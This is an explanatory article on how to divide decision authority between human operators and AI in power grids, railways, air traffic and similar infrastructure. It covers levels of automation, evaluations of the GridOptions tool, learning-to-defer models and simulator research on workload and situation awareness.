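# Shared authority or decision support: how to divide decisions between human operators and AI

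## What it means to share authority with an AI

People who run power grids, railways, airspace and hospitals increasingly work alongside artificial intelligence (AI) that can do part of their job. The operator is whoever runs or supervises the process, such as a grid dispatcher, air traffic controller, clinician, pilot or driver. Authority is the power to act on a judgement, or to stop an action, without another party's consent. Under decision support, the AI informs or recommends, and only the operator can decide and act. Under shared authority, which engineers also call joint decision-making, both the AI and the operator can decide or act on at least some matters.

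Since at least the 1970s, engineers have argued over how to divide decisions between human operators and machines. Those early debates concerned autopilots and remote-controlled submersibles that followed fixed rules. Much of the evidence still comes from automation that does not learn.

### One overloaded line, four arrangements

When a high-voltage line carries more current than its rating allows, the metal heats up and expands. If nobody relieves the load, protective equipment disconnects the line automatically. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload, and a chain of failures can end in a blackout. The operator can reroute power by changing switches in a substation, alter the output of power stations, limit consumption, or draw on batteries, but each of these takes time to work. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli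 and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives every decision a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the lead time of the action. For example, if the line will disconnect in 20 minutes and the switching takes 8 (invented figures), someone has to decide within 12 minutes.

An AI could take part in that decision in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who can act | Who can stop the action | What the operator must know |
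|---|---|---|---|
| Options: the AI lists several remedies | The operator | The operator | Enough about the grid to compare the remedies, and to notice a good one that is missing |
| Approval: the AI recommends one remedy and waits | The AI or the operator, once the operator agrees | The operator, by withholding consent | Whether this remedy is safe, and how many minutes remain |
| Veto: the AI acts unless the operator objects in time | The AI alone | The operator, until the time for objection runs out | That a countdown is running, what the AI is about to do, and any reason it might be wrong |
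| Split control: the AI runs the northern half of the grid, the operator the southern | Each in its own half | Each in its own half, unless the operator also holds an override | What the AI is doing in the north, and how that changes the flows in the south |

Approval and veto work similarly when the operator is attentive, but differently when the operator is busy. Suppose the 12 minutes run out while the operator is on the phone to another control centre. Under approval, the AI does nothing and the line disconnects. Under veto, the AI switches the substation, which is good if the remedy was sound and bad if a repair crew is working there and nobody entered that into the system. A veto also gives the operator very little authority if there is too little time to use it, as when checking a remedy takes five minutes and the window for objection lasts thirty seconds.

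Split control raises a different problem, because actions in one region affect power flows in others. A switching action that relieves a northern line can push current onto a southern one. Mussi and colleagues write that today's human-staffed regional control centres have to fit local decisions into one strategy for the whole grid because the effects of those decisions spread. If an AI is in charge of one region, the operator of the neighbouring region needs a running account of the AI's actions as well as a view of the grid.

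### Modes, stages and levels

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three modes of dividing control between operators and AI in power grids, railways and air traffic. Under AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest good directions, while the operator carries out every action. Under joint human-AI decision-making, the AI and the operator can each observe, decide and act independently, so they need two-way communication about "who is doing what, when, and how". Under full AI-based control, the AI supplies self-contained functions that the operator combines in sequence to complete a task, ideally without having to look inside them. After a fault, the system must still be able to return to lower levels of automation at which the operator can intervene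 in detail.

The boundaries between these modes are not sharp. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that joint decision-making may need less automation of actions so that the operator and the AI can learn from each other. In that case the AI offers specific advice, and the operator accepts, rejects or modifies it. In terms of authority, this is decision support. The label for the middle mode also varies. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's public record of the research project behind the framework, lists the middle level as "human–AI co-learning", a term that describes learning but doesn't specify who may act. Calling a control room's practice "joint decision-making" therefore doesn't establish whether the AI can itself take an action such as throwing a switch.

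An older scheme specifies more precisely which parts of a task the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For the overloaded line, acquisition means reading currents and breaker positions, analysis means working out which lines will exceed their limits and when, selection means choosing the remedy, and implementation means operating the breakers. A grid company could automate acquisition and analysis completely and leave the last two stages to people, which is roughly AI-assisted full human control. The degree of automation depends on both which stages the machine covers and how independently it works in each.

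The four stages refined a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues printed, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows it to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it acts on its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the human. It informs the human only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

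Ladders of this kind have many critics. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, records the objections that such scales lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work permanently, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. It also records the reply that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers link a design to its effects on people, and that a system can change level from one minute to the next. The reply seems right, but split control still fits the ladder badly, because the AI is near the top rung in the north and on no rung in the south, and an average of the two would not describe the arrangement in either area.

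Sharing authority also involves deciding who can change the level of automation. In adaptive automation the system changes its own level, for instance when it detects that the operator's performance is dropping, while in adaptable automation the operator makes the change. The National Academies committee reports that adaptable designs let people anticipate and prepare for the change, but that an operator may be too busy to make it when help would be most useful.

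### Formal authority and real influence

All these schemes describe formal authority, which is the right, under the rules and the software, to act or to stop an action. Real influence is how far a party's contribution determines what happens, and it can differ widely from formal authority. An AI that only ranks options has no formal authority, but if the operator always takes the top option, the ranking determines the decision.

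TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, uses an advisory tool called GridOptions in a Dutch control room to plan for overloads up to 24 hours ahead. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded operators using the tool and broke the interaction into 20 steps. The operator chooses a data source, looks at the forecast overloads, calls up strategies that the tool proposes, compares them, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move. After the operator chooses the data source, every action only selects a view of results the tool has already computed. The operator makes every decision, choosing from the options the tool provides. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list letting operators enter their own remedy and compare it with the tool's as a future improvement.

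GridOptions gives evidence for and against a range of plans rather than a single recommendation, and its designers expect this to discourage both blind acceptance and reflexive rejection. This reasoning is sensible, but Viebahn and colleagues did not test it. None of their sessions included a situation in which the AI offered a poor solution.

People can also shape an AI's decisions without approving any of them individually. In highly automated rail rescheduling, as Mussi and colleagues describe it, software detects a disruption, decides on a response and carries it out. Supervisors can shape all of its decisions by adjusting the priorities between trains and how long a delay must be before the software steps in.

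### Situation awareness and workload

Two properties of the operator recur in nearly every comparison of arrangements for sharing authority. One is situation awareness, which is the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a grid operator with situation awareness knows that a line is at 110 per cent of its limit, that a surge of wind power caused the overload, and that a second line will exceed its limit within 15 minutes.

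The usual direct test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions of this sort, then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. This identifies operators who feel well informed but are not. Because a live power grid can't be frozen, the best measurements come from simulators.

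Workload is the mental and physical demand of the task on the operator. Researchers sometimes infer it from a second task, such as responding to a light, where slower responses suggest less spare capacity. More often they ask operators to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from 1988, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own view of their performance. It is cheap and quick, but its results depend heavily on the test conditions. Viebahn and colleagues gave it to three operators after a few tasks with GridOptions, and all three had a workload score of 0 out of 100. Two of the three had been picked for their skill with the tool, and the study did not compare the same work done without it. The scores mean that the tasks were easy for these operators, but they don't show whether the tool would reduce workload when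 several lines are overloaded. Viebahn and colleagues themselves say that a more stressful situation might give different results.

### The arguments for and against

The case for sharing authority with an AI is easiest to make where time is short. In *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation on AI assistants for control rooms, Bessa says that established tools can be too slow to rearrange a grid in real time. The National Academies committee accepts that an AI may have to carry out actions itself where people cannot keep up, and gives cybersecurity as an example. A second reason is workload. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that airspace capacity is limited mainly by the number of aircraft controllers can monitor, so an AI that took over whole flights could raise it. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reports in *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* that, in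 simulations, a human and a digital controller that took on its own tasks together handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than a sector's present maximum. This figure comes from the system's developer and does not measure errors. A third reason is accuracy. A large grid allows far more combinations of switches than a person can search, and if the AI has found the best one, an operator who mistakenly rejects it leaves the grid in a worse configuration.

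One argument against sharing authority with an AI is that people monitor reliable machines poorly. They get less feedback and grow less engaged, so when the machine fails they do not know the state of the system they must take over. The National Academies committee calls this being out of the loop. Operators' skills also decay. The committee repeats an irony that Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more important in a crisis but gives the human less practice. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors*, published the same year, described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Accountability is another concern. Bessa's presentation assumes that humans remain accountable, which puts an operator in a difficult position when the AI chose and carried out a switching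 action during a phone call.

These objections also apply to decision support. Mussi and colleagues warn that an operator who trusts recommendations too much may neglect the manual steps that would have stopped a cascade, and that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring. The disagreement is about how much worse these problems become when the AI can also act, which experimenters have tried to measure.

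### Where infrastructure stands in 2026

GridOptions, which advises grid operators, is among the first AI decision-support tools in any transmission company's control room. It works only under AI-assisted full human control, and operators still direct switching by telephone. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, several of whom work for grid and railway companies, say more advanced modes can come only after the present version has "sufficiently demonstrated reliability, robustness, and explainability". They say the tool still lacks measures of its own uncertainty and reliability.

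All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues. None of them failed any of the 11 sub-tasks. Four had no difficulty, two had a question near the end, and two needed help more often. Usability scored 91.7 out of 100 among the three operators who rated it, and trust scored a moderate 69.2 among all eight. The study shows that experienced operators can use the tool, but it did not measure whether the tool improves their decisions.

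The newest work with TenneT's operators moves toward conversation between operator and AI but leaves authority with the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe GridOptions as still one-way assistance. In two control room sessions, they asked operators to think aloud and found that decisions depend on how certain the forecast is and how much time is left to use it. As the moment of action approaches, certainty grows but the time shrinks. They then designed a different exchange for each time horizon. For a sudden outage, the AI signals urgency, the operator gives it a region to consider and a five-minute limit, and the operator picks a plan from the results. A day ahead, operator and AI explore several weather forecasts without committing to any plan. The operator decides in every version, including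 the real-time one, where the argument for letting the machine act would be strongest. Nobody has yet run a trial of these designs.

GridOptions and the three modes contribute to AI4REALNET, a European project of about €4 million running from October 2023 to March 2027 that covers power grids, railways and air traffic. The project is the most likely source of a direct comparison between modes, but it has not yet produced one. By September 2025, according to CORDIS, it had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. In May 2026, CORDIS's list of the project's publications contained one study of operators working with an AI tool, the GridOptions evaluation. According to Bessa's slides, the software components were due to be integrated in April 2026 on a machine at the French grid company RTE, with further releases until the project ends.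 Other 2026 work on the project's grid benchmark, such as *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), concerns software agents in simulation.

Newer assistants built on language models also provide decision support. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of such systems, describes one, GAIA, as explicitly advisory, with human dispatchers making the final decisions. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, runs calculations through established engineering tools and explains the results to the operator. Its developers have tested it on standard model grids.

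Air traffic research has gone further, at least in simulators. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) explains that sharing work with an AI may mean handing over particular tasks, particular flights or one mental function, such as analysing information. A flight is a good candidate to hand over if it only passes through the airspace and comes near no other traffic. Four controllers tried a system of this kind, called CODA, in Madrid in March 2025. A yellow circle on the radar screen marked the flights assigned to the AI, so the controllers could see who was handling each one.

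Someone has to show that any such system is reliable before it takes over live traffic, but the grid researchers who demand proof don't specify what would count. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes putting the AI through the regulator-certified simulator course that trainee controllers must pass, with expert instructors among the assessors. This would hold the AI to a standard the profession already trusts. But the course was built to certify a controller, so an AI could pass it without showing how well the human working alongside it would cope if it stopped working.

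## Theory: when the machine should be allowed to act

How much authority an AI should have depends on the operator and on how the two perform together, as well as on the AI's own test results. Formal models help identify which facts matter besides those results. Engineers have studied how the time left to act affects how much authority the AI should have, and whether two imperfect detectors are better than one. Computer scientists have worked out how to divide a stream of cases between a person and a machine, and economists have asked how hard people work when a machine can decide without them.

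### Time left to act

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the right response depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles.

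Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, asked whether the pilot or a computer should make this decision. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) sets out the assumptions of a probability model he had developed in previous years. The engine sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may hesitate without reaching a view, or may misread the situation because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that depend on the circumstances. The model assumes an alert has occurred and calculates the expected loss (the loss from each possible mistake, weighted by its probability) with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge.

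Inagaki proved that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the speed is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why time matters so much. Suppose a machine chooses wrongly in 2 per cent of cases, however little time it has. An operator with one second left acts too late in 15 per cent of cases and chooses wrongly in 1 per cent of the rest. The operator's failure rate is therefore 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.01, or 15.9 per cent, so the machine is the better choice. With thirty seconds left, the operator is late in only 0.1 per cent of cases and the failure rate falls to 1.1 per cent, which makes the operator the better choice. The two are equally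 reliable when the operator is late in about 1 per cent of cases, because this offsets the operator's lower rate of wrong choices.

This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If the machine's mistakes were more than about eight times as serious as the operator's, the operator would be the better choice even with one second left. The result also depends on the operator being more accurate than the machine when there is plenty of time. If the operator were wrong in 3 per cent of cases at any speed, the machine should always decide.

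Some evidence suggests that pilots do hesitate near V1. *Response time to reject a takeoff* (Harris and Khan, 2018) reports a flight simulator study of 16 professional pilots. The pilots responded faster as the aircraft's speed rose, until just before V1, when their response times increased sharply. This fits Inagaki's assumption well, although the study was small and Harris and Khan recommend repeating it with whole crews.

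Better displays can improve a pilot's decisions during takeoff, but Inagaki's 2003 chapter reports that they did not, on their own, make decisions as accurate as those reached when authority moved between people and automation. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", which the pilot has to translate into "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But "Abort" may be right just below V1 and wrong a moment later, while the pilot is still reading it.

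Alternatively, the operator can make the decision, and the machine can act at the last moment if the operator has not. With the invented numbers and one second left, the operator decides 85 per cent of cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, while the machine decides the other 15 per cent and gets 2 per cent wrong. Together they fail in 1.15 per cent of cases, which is better than either alone. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that works this way. The computer warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. The arithmetic holds only if the machine can wait that long and the operator does not become less careful because the machine is there.

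The time an operator has to respond varies greatly between jobs. In a 2005 lecture, Inagaki said that a mid-air collision alert comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and that the pilot should respond within 5 seconds. A terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact, to a driver with little training in how the system works. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, therefore argue that in driving the machine sometimes needs to take authority on its own initiative.

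The best arrangement also depends on what the designer is trying to improve. Inagaki's chapter describes a computer simulation of the response to a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear power station. The simulation compared three arrangements: the automation waited for the operator's approval, acted unless the operator vetoed it, or acted and then informed the operator. The veto arrangement finished the procedure fastest on average, but the operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted before informing the operator.

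### Two detectors

If the operator and the AI both have time to examine a case, someone has to decide what happens when they disagree. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true events it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

Suppose an operator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and an AI has 0.85 and 0.90 (all invented). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance that the other errs on the same case. If either may act alone, the pair misses an event only when both miss it. That happens in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of true events, so the pair's sensitivity is 0.97. Both must leave a harmless case alone to avoid a false alarm, so specificity falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If both must agree before either acts, sensitivity falls to 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and specificity rises to 1 − 0.05 × 0.10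 = 0.995.

The table converts these figures into mistakes per 1,000 cases, of which 10 are true events.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed events | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 49.5 |
| AI alone | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 99.0 |
| Either may act | 0.97 | 0.855 | 0.3 | 143.6 |
| Both must agree | 0.68 | 0.995 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Operator always copies the AI | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 99.0 |

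Letting either party act is a form of shared authority, since each can stop a train or recall a patient without the other's consent. Requiring agreement gives each a veto over the other. Which is better depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm. On these numbers, letting either act beats the operator alone only if a missed event is at least 55 times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring agreement does so only if it is less than 37 times as bad. Between those values, the operator should decide alone, even though the AI is a fairly good detector. The AI alone is never the best of the four arrangements.

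The gains from pairing depend heavily on the operator and the AI judging independently. If the operator always copies the AI, the "either" and "both" rules give the same result, because there is only one judgement. Partial copying can be worse still. Suppose the operator copies the AI in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, and both must agree. The pair then has a sensitivity of 0.765 and a specificity of 0.9475, slightly worse on both measures than the operator alone. Having the operator record a judgement before seeing the AI's would help prevent copying.

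The operator and the AI can also make the same errors without either copying the other. A faulty sensor may mislead both, or some events may be hard for both to detect. If the operator misses every event that the AI misses, letting either act still leaves 1.5 missed events per 1,000 cases, the same as the AI alone. The figure for a real pair would usually lie between 0.3 and 1.5, so a buyer who knows only how accurate each is separately can't predict how well they will do together.

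Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a related arrangement, common in cockpits and power stations, in which an automatic alarm monitors the process and a human investigates when it goes off. Their model allows the errors of human and alarm to be partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold for the best balance of detections and false alarms from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the human and alarm together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

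In an invented example, the operator looks only at cases that the AI flags and has time to check 20 of every 1,000 cases. With the settings in the table, the AI flags about 108 cases, including 8.5 of the 10 true events. If the operator picks 20 of the flagged cases at random, they will contain about 1.6 true events, and the operator will recognise 1.3. A stricter AI, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, flags about 17 cases, including 7 true events. The operator can check them all and recognises 5.6. The operator and the stricter AI together catch more than four times as many events, even though the stricter AI catches fewer by itself.

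These calculations assume that each party's accuracy doesn't change with the rule, though an operator who knows that the AI can also raise the alarm may search less carefully. They also leave out any discussion between the two after a disagreement. Researchers can test such pairings on real patients in breast-screening trials, where an AI can replace one of two independent readers.

### Dividing the work case by case

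An AI can decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a human operator. Computer scientists call the problem of choosing which cases to pass on "learning to defer". Madras and colleagues introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from a single measure of loss for the human and the machine together. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is

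L = E[(1 − r(X)) · 1{h(X) ≠ Y} + r(X) · 1{M ≠ Y}]

X is the information about a case, Y is the correct answer, h(X) is the AI's answer and M is the human's. The deferral rule r(X) equals 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if it passes it to the human. Each expression beginning "1{" equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is the average over all cases. The formula counts the AI's mistakes only on the cases the AI keeps, and the human's only on the cases the human receives.

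The loss is lowest when each case goes to whoever is less likely to get it wrong. An AI that is 90 per cent sure should pass the case on if the human would be right 99 per cent of the time. An AI that is only 60 per cent sure should keep the case if the human would do no better than a coin toss. A rule that passes on every case below a fixed level of AI confidence, such as 75 per cent, would get both of these wrong. If asking a person adds a loss of its own, asking has to reduce the expected loss by more than that amount, as *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states in its version of the rule.

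The formula also implies that the best AI for the team may not be the best AI by itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 600 routine cases and 400 unusual ones, and that a human gets 8 per cent of each kind wrong. The developer can build either a generalist AI, which gets 10 per cent of each kind wrong, or a specialist, which gets 4 per cent of routine cases wrong but 30 per cent of unusual ones.

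Working alone, the generalist makes 100 errors and the specialist makes 144. The generalist is worse than the human on every kind of case, so the best deferral rule sends every case to the human, who makes 80 errors. The specialist can handle the routine cases and leave the unusual ones to the human. It then makes 24 errors and the human makes 32, for a total of 56. A developer who chose the AI that makes fewer errors alone would pick the generalist, which does not reduce the human's 80 errors.

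This is why it makes sense to train the AI for the cases it will handle. Effort spent improving it on unusual cases is wasted if a person will handle those. The argument assumes that the data or the model's flexibility is limited. Otherwise, the developer could reach the lowest possible error on every kind of case at once and wouldn't need to choose which cases to train for.

Training an AI this way is hard because the loss jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change to the model usually doesn't show whether the model is improving. Mozannar and Sontag replaced this loss with a smooth substitute that extends cross-entropy, a standard measure for training classifiers. They proved that the substitute is "consistent", which means roughly that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the original loss. The method needs only examples of the human's past decisions.

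Consistency is a weaker guarantee when the model is not very flexible. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, for several extensions of these substitutes to more than one expert, minimising the substitute may not find a model that divides the work perfectly, even if the limited family available to the developer contains one. This matters because limited models are the ones that benefit from specialising.

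Many organisations buy their AI finished and cannot train it. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses this "two-stage" case, in which the predictors are fixed and only the deferral rule can be trained. In the example, a hospital that had bought the generalist could do no better than send every case to the human, however good its deferral rule. The paper also notes that one small group of experts is often the best choice for most cases, which makes the rule harder to learn.

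The example also assumes that the human has time for all 400 unusual cases. If there is time for only 200, the specialist has to handle the other 200 itself, and the total rises to 100 errors. With the generalist, the human takes any 200 cases and the total is 96. The two AIs tie when the human has time for 220 cases, so a cut in staff can change which one is better to build. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for language models whose human experts have limited capacity. In that setting, the downside of passing on one more case depends on how busy the experts already are.

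The same work also deals with a shortage of feedback. The system receives a human judgement only on the cases it passes on, and only after someone has finished the review. If the AI wrongly keeps a certain kind of case, it gets no human judgement that could correct the mistake. An organisation would therefore need to send people some of the cases the AI would otherwise keep, even when reviewing them is a waste of time according to the rule.

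In learning to defer, the human has the final word on the cases the AI hands over, but the AI's deferral rule determines which cases those are. An operator who never sees a case cannot object to how the AI settled it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the machine more authority by having it learn to correct the expert's answer, whereas the standard set-up uses that answer unchanged. The human then advises and the machine decides, which reverses their usual roles in decision support.

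Authority can also vary by degree. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) describes a policy that gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and the remaining weight to an independently checked reference process. If the AI recommends holding 100 megawatts of reserve power, the reference process recommends 60, and the AI's weight is 0.25, the organisation holds 70. The weight changes as evidence of reliability comes in, and it depends mainly on outside checks and only slightly on the AI's stated confidence. In Dixon's simulations, which used synthetic data and past financial market data, this policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. A simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference process did best when the AI was persistently poor. Blending suits quantities such as money or reserve power, but not yes-or-no actions such as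 opening a circuit breaker.

### Authority and effort

So far we have assumed that the operator's accuracy does not depend on who is in charge. Economists have long questioned that assumption, mostly in studies of managers and their staff. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied how formal authority in organisations differs from real authority, their term for actual influence. A manager who knows little about the options may approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes. But if the manager often overrules the subordinate, the subordinate has less reason to become well informed.

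Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to AI. An organisation must choose between several projects, and at first nobody knows which is which. One project is best for the organisation, another is best for the human employee, and a third is so bad that nobody should choose blindly. Doing nothing is always possible and worth zero. The more effort the human makes, the more likely they are to learn which project is which. The AI finds out with a fixed probability and no effort, and if it does, it recommends the project that is best for the organisation. The organisation first decides who has authority. The human then decides how hard to work, the party without authority reports what it has found, and the party with authority chooses.

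Suppose, using invented payoffs, that the organisation's favourite project is worth 1 to the organisation and 0.4 to the human, while the human's favourite is worth 0.9 to the organisation and 0.8 to the human. The AI identifies the projects in 70 per cent of cases. The human can identify them with probability e, but the effort reduces the human's payoff by e²/2, so the best e for the human equals the human's gain from knowing the projects.

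If the human has authority, knowing the answer brings 0.8, while not knowing it brings 0.4 in the 70 per cent of cases where the AI makes a recommendation. The gain from knowing is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the human learns the answer in 52 per cent of cases. If the AI has authority, the human's knowledge matters only in the 30 per cent of cases where the AI fails, so the gain is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the human learns the answer in 24 per cent of cases.

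The organisation's average payoff under human authority is 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.80. Under AI authority, it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.9, or 0.76. The organisation should leave authority with the human, even though the human finds the answer less often than the AI and then chooses a slightly worse project. Human authority gives the higher payoff because at least one of the two finds the answer in 86 per cent of cases, against 77 per cent under AI authority.

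The result depends on the human's effort changing with who has authority. If the human learned the answer in 52 per cent of cases under either arrangement, AI authority would be worth 0.84 and would be the better choice. The result also depends on the AI's quality. In this example, AI authority becomes better once the AI finds the answer in more than 87.5 per cent of cases. Athey and colleagues give a shortcut for deciding when to favour the AI, but it inverts the ratio between the two levels of effort and so contradicts their payoff formulas.

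Improving the AI can even make the organisation worse off. Without an AI, the human in the example would learn the answer in 80 per cent of cases, giving the organisation a payoff of 0.72. Adding an AI that finds the answer in 20 per cent of cases, while leaving the human in charge, lowers the payoff to 0.704, because the human's reduced effort loses more than the AI adds. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI, or an "antagonistic" one whose recommendations the human dislikes enough to work harder. This follows from their assumptions, but running a control room this way would be reckless. The basic model assumes that the AI either finds the right answer or gives none, and that doing nothing is always safe. A real AI may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and doing nothing about an overloaded power line can lead to a blackout.

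The model also applies less to dispatchers than it might seem to. Human authority encourages effort in the example because the human has a favourite project and gets to choose it. If the dispatcher instead wants exactly what the company wants, the gain from knowing is the same under both arrangements, and so are effort and the organisation's payoff. Effort still falls from 80 per cent without the AI to 24 per cent with it. If control rooms work this way, keeping the AI as decision support would do nothing to prevent people from relying on it too much.

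There is little evidence about which picture is closer to the truth. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, a single-author working paper, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on the design of work around AI and found only 14 that dealt with how to allocate decision authority. Espinal Maya considers this allocation the factor most likely to limit how well people and AI work together, but that is hard to confirm with so few studies.

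### Awareness over time

The models above treat each decision separately, so they don't account for an operator who has lost track of the situation because a machine has been in charge for the past hour. Including this loss of awareness changes some of the worked examples much more than others.

The operator with thirty seconds left chose wrongly in 1 per cent of cases. If a long period of watching raises that rate above 1.9 per cent, the machine should keep authority even with thirty seconds left. The operator would then get still less practice, which would strengthen the case for the machine although the machine had not improved.

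Suppose an operator and an AI both watch for events, and the operator's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If either may act alone, missed events rise from 0.3 to 0.75 per 1,000 cases, still fewer than the AI would miss by itself. If both must agree, missed events rise from 3.2 to 5.75 per 1,000 cases, more than half of all true events. A rule that requires the operator's consent therefore depends much more on the operator staying alert than a rule that lets the AI act alone.

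When the AI handles the routine cases, the operator sees only the unusual ones and may lose a sense of what is normal. In the example with 1,000 cases, dividing the work stays worthwhile until the operator's error rate on unusual cases rises from 8 to 14 per cent. That is a fair margin, but only measurement could show whether real operators stay within it.

Recent theory has begun to account for changes in the human operator. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose availability and reliability vary, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) with experts whose performance shifts over time. A system that detects that an operator is tired could send them fewer cases. But if the operator is doing badly because they are not involved enough, sending fewer cases would make the problem worse. Accuracy would fall in either situation, so the system could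 not identify the cause from that alone.

Inagaki proposes moving control back and forth between operator and machine so that the operator stays involved. His chapter describes three kinds of trigger for a change: a specific event such as an engine failure, a measurement of the operator's workload or performance, and a prediction from a model of the operator's behavior. Events are the easiest to detect but show little about how a particular operator is coping. Measurements do show this, though often only after the operator has needed help. Predictions could come in time if the model were good enough. However, in one experiment that Inagaki describes, control of a tracking task switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and switching too often disrupted people's performance.

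## Simulator experiments: performance, workload and situation awareness

An operator who has watched a machine work for an hour may take over from it badly, and how badly affects how much authority the machine should have. Human-factors researchers have studied this in simulators for more than forty years. Many of them start from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left with the hardest moments in the job, when the automation fails or meets a situation nobody planned for. Handling them takes practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators get from doing the work that has been automated.

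Researchers can test four predictions about raising the degree of automation. Routine performance should improve and workload should fall, but situation awareness and return-to-manual performance (how well the operator does the task after the automation stops working) should also fall. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Most of these experiments used machines that did not learn from data, so the results apply to AI only if people respond to both kinds of system in similar ways.

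### Early experiments with levels of automation

Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, ran two of the best-known early experiments. In the first, published with Kiris in 1995, an expert system helped people with a planning task and then stopped. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that people took longer to decide afterwards. The slowdown was greatest in a group whose expert system acted with the person's consent, so having the final word on each decision did not prevent it.

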